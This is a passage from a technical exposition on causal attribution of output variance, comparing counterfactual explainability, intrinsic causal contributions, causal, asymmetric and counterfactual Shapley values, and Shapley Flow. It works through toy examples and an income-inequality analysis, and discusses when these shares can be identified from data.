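The proof mostly consists of tracking the noise. Leaving a variable out means substituting its equation into the equations of the variables it affects. On the graph, this draws an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects. *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) describes this step in more general terms. The left-out variable's noise becomes part of the noise of a variable further down, and the second condition ensures that it ends up in only one variable's noise, so the noise terms stay independent. The variables in S lose none of their causes, so their equations don't change and they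 pick up no extra noise. The output is also still the same function of all the original noise. Redrawing the noise of a variable in S while keeping the rest fixed therefore changes the output by the same amount in both graphs.

The thermostat shows the difference from the earlier measures. X and E_M again have variance 1.

| | {X} | {M} | {X, M} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual share of X | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
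| Total index of X | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| Shapley effect of X | 1/2 | – | 1/4 |
| Counterfactual share of M | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total index of M | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley effect of M | – | 1 | 3/4 |

If the included set is {X}, the output is Y = X + E_M, and the weather, E_M, counts as noise in the reading. Adding M moves that noise term from the equation for the reading to the equation for the room. Redrawing the setting changes the reading by E_X′ − E_X with or without M, so the setting's share stays at 1/2, but its total index and Shapley effect fall when M is added.

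This makes the measure well suited to questions about root causes, because an analyst can add intermediate steps, for example to show how a policy works, without reducing the share of variation attributed to the policy. The theorem applies to the true shares, so estimates from data can still change. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, estimate that age explains 0.128 of the variation in whether criminal defendants reoffend when the graph includes two intermediate variables, and 0.090 when it doesn't.

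### What happens when the analyst adds a cause

The theorem's guarantee does not cover M. If the analysis starts with the room temperature alone, its share is 1. Adding the thermostat setting lowers that share to 1/2, and the room temperature's total index falls by the same amount.

This happens because {M} is not an ancestral set once the setting X is in the graph. When X is left out, its variation counts as part of the room temperature's own noise. Including X moves that variation to X and leaves M with only the variation from the weather, even though the room and the thermometer work exactly as before.

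The theorem also implies that if an analyst adds causes of an ancestral set that affect the output only through that set, the set and the added causes together have the same share that the set had before. X and M together still account for 1, and only the division between them is new. The same is true of their Shapley effects.

X could lose credit in the same way. Suppose the setting depends partly on how many people are at home, which accounts for 0.6 of its variance. Adding the number of people to the graph lowers the setting's share from 0.5 to 0.2 and gives the other 0.3 to the number of people. The room temperature's share stays at 0.5 because its only direct cause was already in the analysis. So an intermediate variable's share stops changing once the graph includes all of its direct causes, but a root's share can still fall if someone adds a cause of it.

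Genes are a practical example, because a person's genes come from their parents. In a simple additive example from Lei and colleagues, genes account for 0.67 of the variance in a trait when the imaginary twin's genes are drawn from the whole population. When the twin's genes come from the same parents, the share is 0.33, because only the random way in which parents pass on their genes is redrawn. The parents' genes came from the grandparents, and so on back, so Lei and colleagues suggest thinking of the larger figure as "infinite-generation" heritability.

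## Other causal measures and what changes them

Counterfactual explainability keeps the thermostat's share at 1/2 because Gao and Zhao redraw only a variable's own noise and credit the variable with the whole of every interaction it is part of. Several other measures also use causal graphs but differ in one or both of these choices, so adding an intermediate step, or even an exact copy of a variable, can change the shares they assign.

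### Intrinsic causal contribution

Suppose train C must wait for train B, and B must wait for train A. Train A often runs late, while B and C add little delay of their own. C's delay follows B's closely, but A should get most of the credit for C's delay because most of B's delay came from A. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* to introduce a measure they first proposed in 2020. PyWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a guide to open-source software for the method, describes the measure as the influence a variable does not inherit from its direct causes.

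In their other example, three authors work on a document one after another. The final version contains everyone's work, but the third author contributed only the changes to the second author's version.

In the train example, suppose A, B and C each add an independent delay of their own, with variances of 16, 2 and 2. B's total delay then has a variance of 18, and C's has a variance of 20, so B's total delay predicts 90 percent of the variance in C's. The intrinsic causal contributions to the variance in C's total delay are 80 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 10 percent for C.

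The definition starts, as Gao and Zhao's does, by writing the output as a function of independent noise terms. Let T be a set of noise terms that somebody already knows, and let ψ be the uncertainty about the output that remains. The contribution of variable k's noise, N_k, is the further uncertainty that disappears when N_k becomes known too:

C(k | T) = ψ(Y | N_T) − ψ(Y | N_T, N_k).

The uncertainty can be the average remaining variance or the entropy, which is measured in bits and also works for categorical outputs. C(k | T) depends on which noise terms are already in T, so Janzing and colleagues use Shapley's rule to average it over all orders in which the terms can be added. With variance, the result divided by Var(Y) is the Shapley effect of the noise term. The output's own noise is also included, so the contributions always sum to 1.

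When the noise terms add up, as in the train example, the intrinsic causal contribution of each term is its own share of the variance, and counterfactual explainability gives the same figures. The two measures differ when there are interactions. In the staircase lamp example with two independent switches, each switch has a counterfactual explainability of 1 but an intrinsic causal contribution of 1/2.

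*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies the measure to neural networks by treating a network as a set of structural equations, and also relates the measure to Sobol' indices.

### Intervening without disturbing the timetable

Nobody can intervene on a noise term directly, so it is not obvious that its contribution is causal. Janzing and colleagues address this with what they call structure-preserving interventions.

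An ordinary intervention might hold train B for exactly ten minutes every day, whatever A does. That breaks the link between A and B and changes the joint distribution of the delays. In a structure-preserving intervention, a dispatcher looks at A's delay each day, adds a random extra delay drawn from those B usually adds itself, and holds B for the total. In symbols, the dispatcher sets X_k to f_k(pa_k, n′), where pa_k is the actual values of X_k's causes, f_k is the structural equation of X_k, and n′ is a fresh draw of its noise.

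The railway's records would look the same as before, because B's delay depends on A's in the usual way. But the dispatcher now chooses n′ and can observe how C's delay responds to it. To do this, the dispatcher must know B's structural equation, which may be impossible to learn from data alone.

### What changes an intrinsic contribution

Janzing and colleagues examine three changes to the graph, the simplest of which is inserting an exact copy of a variable. If a display board repeats A's delay and B's driver reads the board, the board has no noise of its own, so its contribution is 0. Its noise term is a null player, so every other contribution stays the same.

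Dropping an ancestor does change the figures. If the records for train A are missing, A's delays count as part of B's own noise, and B's contribution rises from 10 to 90 percent. Janzing and colleagues defend this as intended, because "intrinsic" means not inherited from anything else in the graph, and without A, B has nothing in the graph to inherit from. Counterfactual explainability changes in the same way, as it did for room temperature when the thermostat setting was left out. Still, a report that gave the 90 percent without mentioning that A was missing would be unfair to B's driver.

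Dropping an intermediate variable is more troublesome because it can change the source's contribution even though the source's equation stays the same. Suppose three children play a whispering game. The first picks "yes" or "no" at random. The second tosses a coin to decide whether to pass the word on unchanged or reversed, and the third does the same before announcing the result. The announcement is the product of three fair coins with values +1 and −1, so each child contributes 1/3. If we leave the second child out of the graph, the two reversals combine into a single coin, which belongs to the third child, and the first child's contribution rises to 1/2. The arithmetic is the same as in the ABC example, but applied to noise terms. The first child's counterfactual share is 1 in both graphs.

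The change is smaller when the children rarely reverse the word. If each reversal has a probability of 0.1, the first child's contribution is about 0.683 with the second child in the graph and 0.705 without. If the noise terms only add up, the contribution does not change. When variance is the measure of uncertainty, merging two other noise terms never lowers a source's contribution, because each interaction is then divided among the same number of terms or fewer.

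Dividing the interactions differently would not prevent the first child's share from changing. Any rule that divides the whole variance and treats interchangeable noise terms alike must give each coin 1/3 when there are three coins and 1/2 when there are two. Counterfactual explainability avoids this change because its shares may sum to more than 1.

### Causal Shapley values

Intrinsic causal contributions at least redraw only the noise. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use ordinary interventions instead. Their method explains single predictions. For a set S of variables, they compute

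v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

the average prediction if someone set the variables in S to their actual values by force. They then apply Shapley's rule to v. The "do" distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. A warm day is a clue that it is summer, but heating the air does not change the season.

One test of causal Shapley values used bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where the season affects the temperature and both help to predict demand. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Ignoring the causal link between season and temperature produced nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed.

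Heskes and colleagues also compare several graphs with the same joint distribution, for a model that uses only one of two correlated variables. The unused variable gets credit if it affects the used one, but not if the used one affects it or if the correlation comes from a hidden common cause. In the lender's case, rent therefore gets 0 if income affects rent, whether or not income is in the analysis.

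*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) also builds a Shapley measure on ordinary interventions and supports it with axioms for causal contributions. The measure still averages over the orders in which variables are added, so copies of a variable remain a problem.

Causal Shapley values can be compared with shares of variance if v(S) is defined as the variance of E[Y | do(X_S)] divided by Var(Y), with the values of X_S drawn from their usual joint distribution. Janzing and colleagues apply this version to a source whose exact copy lies between it and the output. Setting either the source or the copy determines the output, so each alone explains all the variance. Shapley's rule therefore gives each of them half, whereas the source would get 1 if the copy were left out.

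If train A's delay reaches train B only through the display board, adding the board to the causal graph halves A's share. If nobody reads the board, its share is 0 and A's share does not change. In a causal graph, a copy therefore reduces the source's share if it passes on the source's influence, but not if it has no effects.

The same thing happens with intermediate variables that are not exact copies. The thermostat setting has a causal Shapley share of 1/2 on its own and 1/4 once the room temperature is included, the same as its ordinary Shapley effect.

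An ordinary intervention can also still miss an effect that depends on an omitted variable. Flipping the downstairs switch of the staircase lamp always turns the lamp on or off. But if the analysis includes only that switch, setting it doesn't change how often the lamp is on, because the upstairs switch is in a random position. E[Y | do(A)] averages over those positions and is therefore constant, so the downstairs switch gets 0. It gets 1/2 when the upstairs switch is added to the analysis.

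### Asymmetric Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes handling copies by changing the orders instead of the interventions. It counts only the orders in which causes enter before their effects, and keeps the ordinary value function, which is based on observing the variables. If a source has an exact copy, the source always enters first and gets all the credit. The thermostat's share likewise stays at 1/2 when the room temperature is added.

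Asymmetric Shapley values work well when variables overlap, but badly when they interact. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) studies the method in terms of explained variance. In one example, two independent normal variables with variance 1 produce the output (2X₁ + 2X₂)². The variables play identical roles in the formula, but if X₁ must enter first, X₂ gets three times as much credit. If the output is X₁X₂, X₂ gets all the credit. The method credits an interaction to whichever variable completes it, often the later one, although it was meant to favour early causes.

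Adding an arrow to the causal graph can change the credit given to inputs even if the arrow represents no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 1/4. Adding an arrow of strength zero between the inputs changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, although the data, the model and the effect of each input stay the same.

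Copies can also cause trouble again once there is an interaction. Take the lamp with two independent switches, and let a small light show the position of the downstairs switch. Without the light, both orders of the switches are allowed, so each switch gets 1/2. With it, there are three allowed orders, because the downstairs switch must enter before its light:

- downstairs switch, light, upstairs switch
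- downstairs switch, upstairs switch, light
- upstairs switch, downstairs switch, light

The upstairs switch completes the pair in the first two orders, and the downstairs switch completes it only in the last. If all three orders count equally, adding a light that affects nothing lowers the downstairs switch's share to 1/3 and raises the upstairs switch's share to 2/3.

Kelen and colleagues conclude that the method is not always reliable for finding root causes. They recommend using it only for models that sum a separate function of each variable, with no interactions between variables. Heskes and colleagues say asymmetric values can be useful when events have a clear order in time.

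In the decoder, W₁ and W₃ are coin tosses, and their product gives both W₂ and the output. The causal measures behave very differently on this example. The table gives W₁'s share under the variance version of each measure.

| Included set | Intrinsic causal contribution | Causal Shapley value | Asymmetric Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W₁} | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| {W₁, W₂} | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| {W₁, W₃} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
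| {W₁, W₂, W₃} | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The intrinsic causal contribution stays the same here because the output always depends on the noise from exactly two coins, however the analyst assigns the coins to variables. The causal Shapley values match the ordinary Shapley effects in every row. They do better for the encoder, which computes W₃ as a by-product. There, W₁ gets 0 in every set, including {W₁, W₃}, where its ordinary Shapley effect is 1/2. Ordinary interventions therefore remove the credit W₁ got only because W₃ is a collider, but they do not make W₁'s share consistent across sets when W₁ has a real effect.

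### Credit for arrows

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object that causal Shapley values reduce a variable's credit merely because variables further downstream are in the graph. Their example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which affect how wet the pavement is. Methods that ignore the graph give the season no credit, asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit, and causal Shapley values divide the credit between the season and the variables it affects.

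Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by giving credit to the arrows. They compare the case to be explained with a background case, such as a typical day, and start with every variable at its background value. Each arrow then passes on the new value of the variable at its tail and gets credit for the resulting change in the output. This credit can depend on the order of the arrows, so they average it over the permitted orders. A variable's importance is the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows.

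Their main new axiom is boundary consistency. A boundary is a cut through the graph that separates what counts as input from what counts as part of the model. The axiom requires an arrow that crosses two different boundaries to get the same credit under both. Without this requirement, they argue, describing a model in more detail could change the credit further upstream even though the model was the same.

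On a day when the thermostat is set two degrees above its usual setting and the weather adds another degree, the thermometer reads three degrees above normal. The arrow from the setting to the room gets 2, the arrow from the weather to the room gets 1, and the arrow from the room to the reading gets 3. If the analyst splits the last arrow by inserting a perfect copy of the room temperature, both halves get 3 and the arrow from the setting still gets 2.

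These credits overlap because the three degrees that leave the room are the same three that entered it. They add up to the whole change only across a boundary, not over all the variables, so the setting and the room can both keep full credit. But if no input affects another, Shapley Flow reduces to the ordinary Shapley rule. In that case, merging or splitting inputs that interact can still change the credit of the others.

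### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, also explain single events. They follow the philosopher David Lewis, who held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. They consider how the outcome would have differed if some of the variables had taken their values from another, randomly chosen case while the background conditions of the actual case stayed the same.

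One causal measure involves changing several variables at once, because changing only one may have no effect. For example, if it rained and the sprinkler was on, the grass would still be wet if only one of them were removed. For each set of variables, the measure uses the average difference between the actual outcome and the outcome after those variables are changed. Shapley's rule then divides the total difference among the variables.

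Holding the background conditions fixed solves the problem of an unrecorded interacting variable, at least for a single event. Suppose both switches of the staircase lamp are up and the lamp is on, but nobody recorded the upstairs switch. Since the lamp is on only when the switches match, the analyst can infer that the upstairs switch was up, and that the lamp would have been off if only the downstairs switch had been down. If "on" is coded as +1 and "off" as −1, the average outcome with the upstairs switch up and a random downstairs position is 0. The downstairs switch is therefore credited with the full difference of 1, whereas its causal Shapley value would be 0.

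However, once the analyst records the upstairs switch, the downstairs switch's credit falls to 1/2, because Shapley's rule now divides the difference between them. Adding an exact copy of a variable has the same effect. If the original influences the output only through its copy, changing either produces the same difference, so each gets half the credit. Lee and colleagues prove that their values meet three requirements: a variable that could not have made a difference gets no credit, variables that made a difference generally get some, and unusual causes get more than ordinary ones. None of these requires a variable's credit to stay the same when another variable is added.

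The table compares the methods for the day when the reading was three degrees above normal.

| Method | Setting, without the room in the graph | Setting, with the room in the graph | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley Flow | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The thermostat setting raised the reading by two degrees, whether or not anyone measured the room temperature. The first two methods divide those two degrees equally between the setting and the room temperature, through which the setting affected the reading.

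### Treating a model's inputs as the causes of its output

All of these methods need a causal graph of the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that explaining an algorithm does not require one, because the algorithm's inputs cause its output regardless of how the things they describe affect each other. For example, an applicant's income may affect their rent, but anyone can change the income entered into the lender's program without changing the rent entered.

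They therefore distinguish a person's true characteristics from the values that go into the program. If someone sets the inputs in a set T, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution and do not respond:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, the remaining inputs)].

The average on the right does not depend on any correlation between the inputs in T and the rest. The SHAP software used this average as an approximation, on the assumption that the inputs were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum consider it the correct quantity rather than an approximation.

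The main advantage of the new rule is that an unused input always gets a credit of 0. They illustrate this with a program that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where the two inputs are always equal and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, observing x₂ reveals x₁, so ordinary conditioning gives x₂ a credit of 1/4. The new rule gives x₂ a credit of 0 because changing x₂ in the program has no effect. Adding unused columns never changes any credit, however strongly they correlate with the used ones.

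They also compared the two approaches on linear models, including models of smartphone movement data with 10,299 cases, and got smaller errors by ignoring the correlations. But they measured error against each input's coefficient multiplied by its distance from its mean. That is the right benchmark for finding out how the formula uses its inputs, but the comparison can't establish that this is the right question to ask. Heskes and colleagues object that ignoring the correlations overlooks root causes, such as genetic markers, that act only through other inputs.

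The three coins expose a different weakness. Give all three to two programs, one of which returns w₂ and the other w₁ times w₃. The product of the coins is always 1, so the programs agree on every case that can occur. Now redraw one input at a time, keep the other two, and compute the total index from the change in the output:

| Input | Share if the program returns w₂ | Share if the program returns w₁ times w₃ |
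|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0 | 1 |
| W₂ | 1 | 0 |
| W₃ | 0 | 1 |

The two analyses have the same output, real cases and list of inputs, but they give opposite explanations. The difference comes entirely from cases that never happen in reality. Whenever a redraw changes W₁ alone, the product of the three coins becomes −1, and the programs disagree only when the product is −1. Gao and Zhao point out that independent inputs don't have this problem, because two formulas that agree with probability 1 then give the same total indices.

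A developer who trained a model on the coins could end up with either program, because the two would agree on every case in the training data and so be equally accurate on it. Wang and colleagues describe the wider disagreement as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. Redrawing inputs independently shows how the model's formula works, but it may give the model combinations of inputs that make no sense.

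A lender could also exploit the gap. In the earlier score, age accounted for 0.8 of the variance and income, which was independent of age, accounted for the rest. If the program reads the age column, that column gets the whole 0.8. If the program instead calculates age from year of birth, the age column's share drops to 0, though every applicant's score stays the same. An auditor who redraws age and year of birth together, so that they still match, will find that the pair's share is 0.8 in both programs.

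## What data can establish about the causal measures

A causal share compares what happened to a unit with what would have happened to the same unit after a redraw, but records contain only what happened. So even with the right causal graph and unlimited data, an analyst can often find only a range for the share, a limitation statisticians call partial identification.

### Two models with the same records

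Gao and Zhao illustrate the problem with the graph W₁ → W₂ → Y. To make their example concrete, let a fair coin decide whether a patient gets a drug (W₁ = +1) or a placebo (W₁ = −1). W₂ is the patient's hormone level relative to normal, and Y is the reading on a monitor that shows the level exactly. There are two equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell them apart. The drug could work in either of these ways:

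| Model | Type of patient | Level on placebo | Level on drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Even | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Uneven | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Uneven | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A fair coin variable E₂ represents a patient's type. The even model is W₂ = W₁ + E₂, and the uneven model is W₂ = W₁ + W₁E₂. In the even model, the drug raises every patient's level by 2. In the uneven model, it raises the level by 4 in half the patients and has no effect on the rest.

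A trial would give the same results either way. Half the patients on placebo would have a level of −2 and half a level of 0, while half the patients on the drug would have a level of 0 and half a level of 2. Adding more patients would not help distinguish the two cases, because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo.

The drug's counterfactual share, however, differs between the two models. The reading has a variance of 2 in both, and a redraw changes the treatment half the time. In the even model, each change of treatment moves the reading by 2, so the average squared change is 2 and the share is 1/2. In the uneven model, a change of treatment moves the reading by 4 for half the patients and by 0 for the others, so the average squared change is 4 and the share is 1.

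The extra 1/2 in the uneven model is an interaction between the drug and the type of patient. The trial can measure the drug's average effect, which is 2 in both models, but not how much the effect varies from patient to patient. Leaving the hormone level out of the analysis doesn't help, because by the consistency theorem the shares would still be 1/2 and 1.

### Why the model's code may not be enough

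In this example, the output is a deterministic function of W₂. An analyst could have the monitor's complete source code and still not know the drug's share, because the code does not show how the drug affects the hormone.

Gao and Zhao note that global sensitivity analysis avoids the problem by assuming that the explanatory variables determine the output. As long as none of those variables affects another, the analyst can redraw any of them and rerun the code. If they affect one another, rerunning the code shows only how the variables directly affect the output.

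The lender's records also cannot determine rent's share. The lender's score is the applicant's income, and in the case where rent affects income, rent's share was 0.81. That figure assumed that the noise, which is the rest of income, is added to the part that depends on rent. If the noise instead changed sign for applicants with below-average rents, rent's share would be 1. The records would look the same in both cases, because the noise is normal and therefore symmetric around zero.

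### A coin toss and an encrypted message

Intrinsic causal contribution, which applies Shapley's rule to the noise terms, has the same difficulty. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* gives an example with two bits, X₁ and X₂, in which X₁ and the noise N are both fair coin tosses. In one model, X₂ is the exclusive-or of X₁ and N, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In the other, X₂ equals N. In both models, X₁ and X₂ look like two unrelated coin tosses.

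The exclusive-or behaves like the staircase lamp with two independent switches, so X₁ has an intrinsic contribution of 1/2 and a counterfactual share of 1. When X₂ equals N, both values are 0.

Janzing and colleagues respond with an encryption example to defend a measure that depends on the structural equations as well as on the distribution. As in a one-time pad, X₁ is the message, N is the key and their exclusive-or is the encrypted message. A different message with the same key would have produced a different encrypted message, even though the records show no association between X₁ and the encrypted message.

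That is a good argument for the definition, but it doesn't help an analyst who has only the records work out which equation is true. In practice, the analyst chooses a form for the equations, such as one in which the noise is additive. The PyWhy software needs a model of this kind to compute the contributions. Saha and colleagues describe their version for neural networks as identifiable, meaning that the data determine a single value. When the network's inputs affect one another, any such guarantee must rest on an assumption about how they do so.

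### Assuming that ranks stay the same

Gao and Zhao get a single value by assuming comonotonicity, which means that a unit's rank within its group would be the same under every intervention. Formally, for any two settings of a variable's direct causes, a non-decreasing function maps the variable's value under one setting to its value under the other.

The even model satisfies comonotonicity. It adds 2 to every patient's level, so the patients with the higher level on placebo also have the higher level on the drug. The uneven model reverses the order, because patients at −2 on placebo would be at 2 on the drug, while patients at 0 would stay at 0. An analyst who assumes comonotonicity therefore rules out the uneven model and gives the drug a share of 1/2.

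The assumption works because it links the two groups in a way the data alone cannot. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) shows how a similar assumption gives the missing value for one unit, which is the value in the other group at the same percentile the unit has in its own group. For example, a woman who earns more than 70 percent of comparable women would, as a man, have earned more than 70 percent of comparable men.

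Comonotonicity holds whenever the noise is additive, because adding the same amount to everyone preserves the order. It also allows the spread to differ between groups. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) compares it with several related assumptions and finds it the weakest. Unlike strict monotonicity, it allows outcomes with only a few possible values.

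Comonotonicity is still a strong assumption. Someone who would be among the best-paid people without a degree, as a builder with their own firm, might be among the worst-paid people with a degree. If the outcome is whether a patient survives, comonotonicity means that a drug that saves some patients can't kill others.

The staircase lamp shows how badly the comonotonicity assumption can fail. If the analyst records both switches, their positions determine the lamp's state, so the assumption holds automatically and the downstairs switch gets its correct share of 1. If the analyst records only the downstairs switch, the lamp is on half the time whichever position that switch is in. Matching percentiles then implies that flipping the switch never changes the lamp, so the switch gets a share of 0.

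The hidden-partner problem also arises here. The consistency theorem guarantees that the true share is 1 in both analyses, but comonotonicity can hold for one set of variables and not for a smaller one. An analyst who assumes comonotonicity in both analyses can therefore get different shares, even with unlimited data.

### From records to an estimate

Once the analyst accepts comonotonicity and a causal graph, the redrawing works as before, but it first requires a way to simulate the noise. Gao and Zhao estimate a quantile function for every variable, including the output. This function gives the variable's value at each percentile for any setting of its direct causes. A random number between 0 and 1 serves as the variable's noise and sets the percentile, which the quantile function turns into a value. To redraw one variable's noise, the analyst draws a new percentile for it and keeps the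 others' percentiles the same.

Estimating the quantile functions takes most of the work, and Gao and Zhao consider three methods for doing it. The simplest method estimates each variable's mean from its causes and assumes that the noise has the same distribution whatever values the causes take. Another assumes normal noise but lets its spread depend on the causes. The most flexible method estimates the percentiles directly, with no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

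### What explains income in the United States

Gao and Zhao applied the method to two public datasets on the incomes of American adults, one from 1994 and one from 2018. The 1994 sample contained 36,566 working people who were at least 25 years old and born in the United States. The 2018 dataset had over 1.6 million records, from which the researchers drew 50,000 at random. They divided people into eight age groups and analysed each group separately.

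The output was the logarithm of annual income, which keeps a few very high incomes from dominating the variance. The explanatory variables were sex, race and education, measured roughly in years of schooling. In the causal graph, sex and race are roots, both can affect education, and all three can affect income. Sex can therefore affect income directly or through education.

For education and income, boosted decision trees estimated 50 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th in steps of two, and the researchers filled in the values between them with straight lines. They then used 1,000 random draws to calculate the shares. Zhao gives the results for three of the age groups:

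| Year | Age | Race | Sex | Education | Sex–education interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25–29 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 1994 | 40–44 | 0.010 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.021 |
| 1994 | Over 60 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.030 |
| 2018 | 25–29 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.007 |
| 2018 | 40–44 | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.157 | 0.011 |
| 2018 | Over 60 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.006 |

Across all age groups, education's share ranges from 5.4 to 15.7 percent. Gao and Zhao give a range of 1.3 to 9.3 percent for sex, although their estimate for people over 60 in 1994 is about 9.5 percent. Race explains little in any group. If the other interactions are negligible, the three variables together account for 8 to 21 percent of the variance in the groups shown. The rest comes from income's noise term, which includes occupation, working hours, luck and everything else that isn't in the graph.

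The interaction means that the effect of schooling on income differs between men and women. Gao and Zhao estimate the interaction's share at a third to a half of sex's share. That fits the 1994 figures in the table, but in 2018 the interaction's share was about a fifth of sex's share at ages 40 to 44, and an eighth among people over 60.

Sex explained a smaller share of the variance in income in 2018 than in 1994, and a smaller share among people in their late twenties than in older groups. Gao and Zhao read this as a sign that income inequality between men and women is narrowing, possibly because women have gained better access to higher education and careers. This is plausible, but sex's share could also fall if the gap between men and women stayed the same while incomes became more unequal for other reasons, because the total variance would be larger.

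The causal graph may also be wrong. Rich parents can help their children both stay in school and find well-paid jobs. If they do, the noise in education isn't independent of the noise in income, and education has no valid counterfactual share in this graph. Sex doesn't have this problem, because parents' wealth doesn't affect a child's sex. However, the 1994 data cover only people who work, and sex can affect who works.

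### Three graphs that should agree

Sex is a root in the causal graph, so its share should stay the same when race and education are removed from the analysis. Gao and Zhao checked this by estimating the share with three graphs. For people over 60 in 1994, Zhao reports a share of 0.095 with all three explanatory variables, 0.102 with race and sex, and 0.11 with sex alone.

Gao and Zhao attribute such differences to the quantile functions, which are estimated separately and may not fit together. The failure of comonotonicity seen with the lamp could also cause a difference, but in the opposite direction. The graph with sex alone matches the percentiles of income directly, which gives the lowest share that the incomes of men and women allow. With perfect estimates, leaving out race and education could therefore only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The figure rose, so at least part of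 the difference must be estimation error, including the noise from using only 1,000 draws.

The researchers also calculated a Shapley value for sex with each graph. With sex alone in the graph, this value equals the counterfactual share. With all three variables, Shapley's rule assigns half of the sex–education interaction to education. Even without estimation error, this lowers the value for sex from 0.095 to 0.080 for people over 60 in 1994. For people aged 25 to 29 in 2018, the value falls by more than a quarter, from 0.013 to about 0.009. Gao and Zhao found that the estimated Shapley values varied considerably more across the graphs than the counterfactual shares did.

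### A different estimator can change the result more than a different graph

The method for estimating the noise affected the estimates far more than the choice of graph did. When Gao and Zhao assumed the noise had the same distribution everywhere, education's share fell to as little as a fifth of the main estimate. When they assumed normal noise, the share for sex rose to as much as three times the main estimate.

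There are good reasons to prefer the direct percentile estimates. Years of schooling cluster at milestones such as the end of high school, and incomes are skewed, with a spread that differs between groups. Assuming the same noise for everyone ignores those differences in spread, and assuming normal noise misses the extreme incomes. Missing them makes the estimated total variance too small and every share of it too large.

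All three methods assume comonotonicity, so even perfect agreement among them would not have shown that the assumption was true.

### The range without comonotonicity

Without comonotonicity, the data leave a very wide range. Gao and Zhao calculated these limits for 1994:

| Age | Race | Sex | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 0.01 to 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.05 to 0.94 |
| 40–44 | 0.01 to 0.92 | 0.06 to 0.97 | 0.09 to 0.90 |
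| Over 60 | 0.004 to 0.89 | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

The lower limits are the estimates from the main analysis. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the data and the graph can't even establish whether education explains more of the variance than race.

In the extreme case, data on a variable with two values are consistent with shares of both 0 and 1. This happens, for example, if half the population are women and the incomes of men and women have the same symmetric distribution. Sex has a share of 0 if everyone would keep the same rank as a member of the other sex, and a share of 1 if every rank would be reversed, so that the best-paid woman would have been the worst-paid man. Lei and colleagues prove that keeping and reversing the ranks give the exact lower and upper limits for a gene with two versions.

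A share of 0.97 for sex is hard to believe because nobody expects ranks to reverse completely, but smaller departures from comonotonicity also matter. In the same example, if a person's actual income and their income as a member of the other sex have a correlation of r, the share of sex is (1 − r)/2. A correlation of 0.8 would give a share of 0.1, which is larger than most of the estimates for sex in the income study. That share would come entirely from people changing rank, with no visible difference between men and women. The reported shares are therefore better read as minimums than as best guesses.

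Gao and Zhao say that the comonotone value is a lower limit provided that the set of variables has no gaps, meaning that no chain of arrows leaves the set and comes back into it. When the graph contains an intermediate step, the analyst has to match the ranks of the output, not those of the intermediate step, to get the lower limit. Suppose a room is at 18 or 19 degrees with the thermostat on low and at 20 or 21 on high, depending on the weather, and people are comfortable only at 19 or 20. Matching the ranks of the temperatures pairs 18 with 20 and 19 with 21. Changing the setting then always changes whether people are comfortable, so the setting's share is 1. But the weather could instead pair 18 with 21 and 19 with 20, and then the share would be 0.

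Upper limits are harder to calculate when a variable has more than two values, because three groups can't all be in reverse order of one another. Lei and colleagues show that when three versions of a gene are equally common and the trait has the same normal distribution for each, reversing the ranks gives a useless limit of 4/3. The exact upper limit in such cases is still an open problem.

### How recording another variable narrows the range

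A more useful upper limit comes from the environment. If a recorded environmental variable X is independent of the genes, then genes can't explain the part of the variance that X predicts by itself. Lei and colleagues express this as

ξ(G) ≤ 1 − Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

In one of their models, a trait equals the number of copies of a gene, multiplied by an environmental variable, plus noise. One can imagine a plant that grows taller with each copy, by an amount that depends on the rainfall. The gene's share is 0.45 whether or not anyone records the rainfall, but the limits change:

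| | True share | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall unrecorded | 0.45 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Rainfall recorded | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

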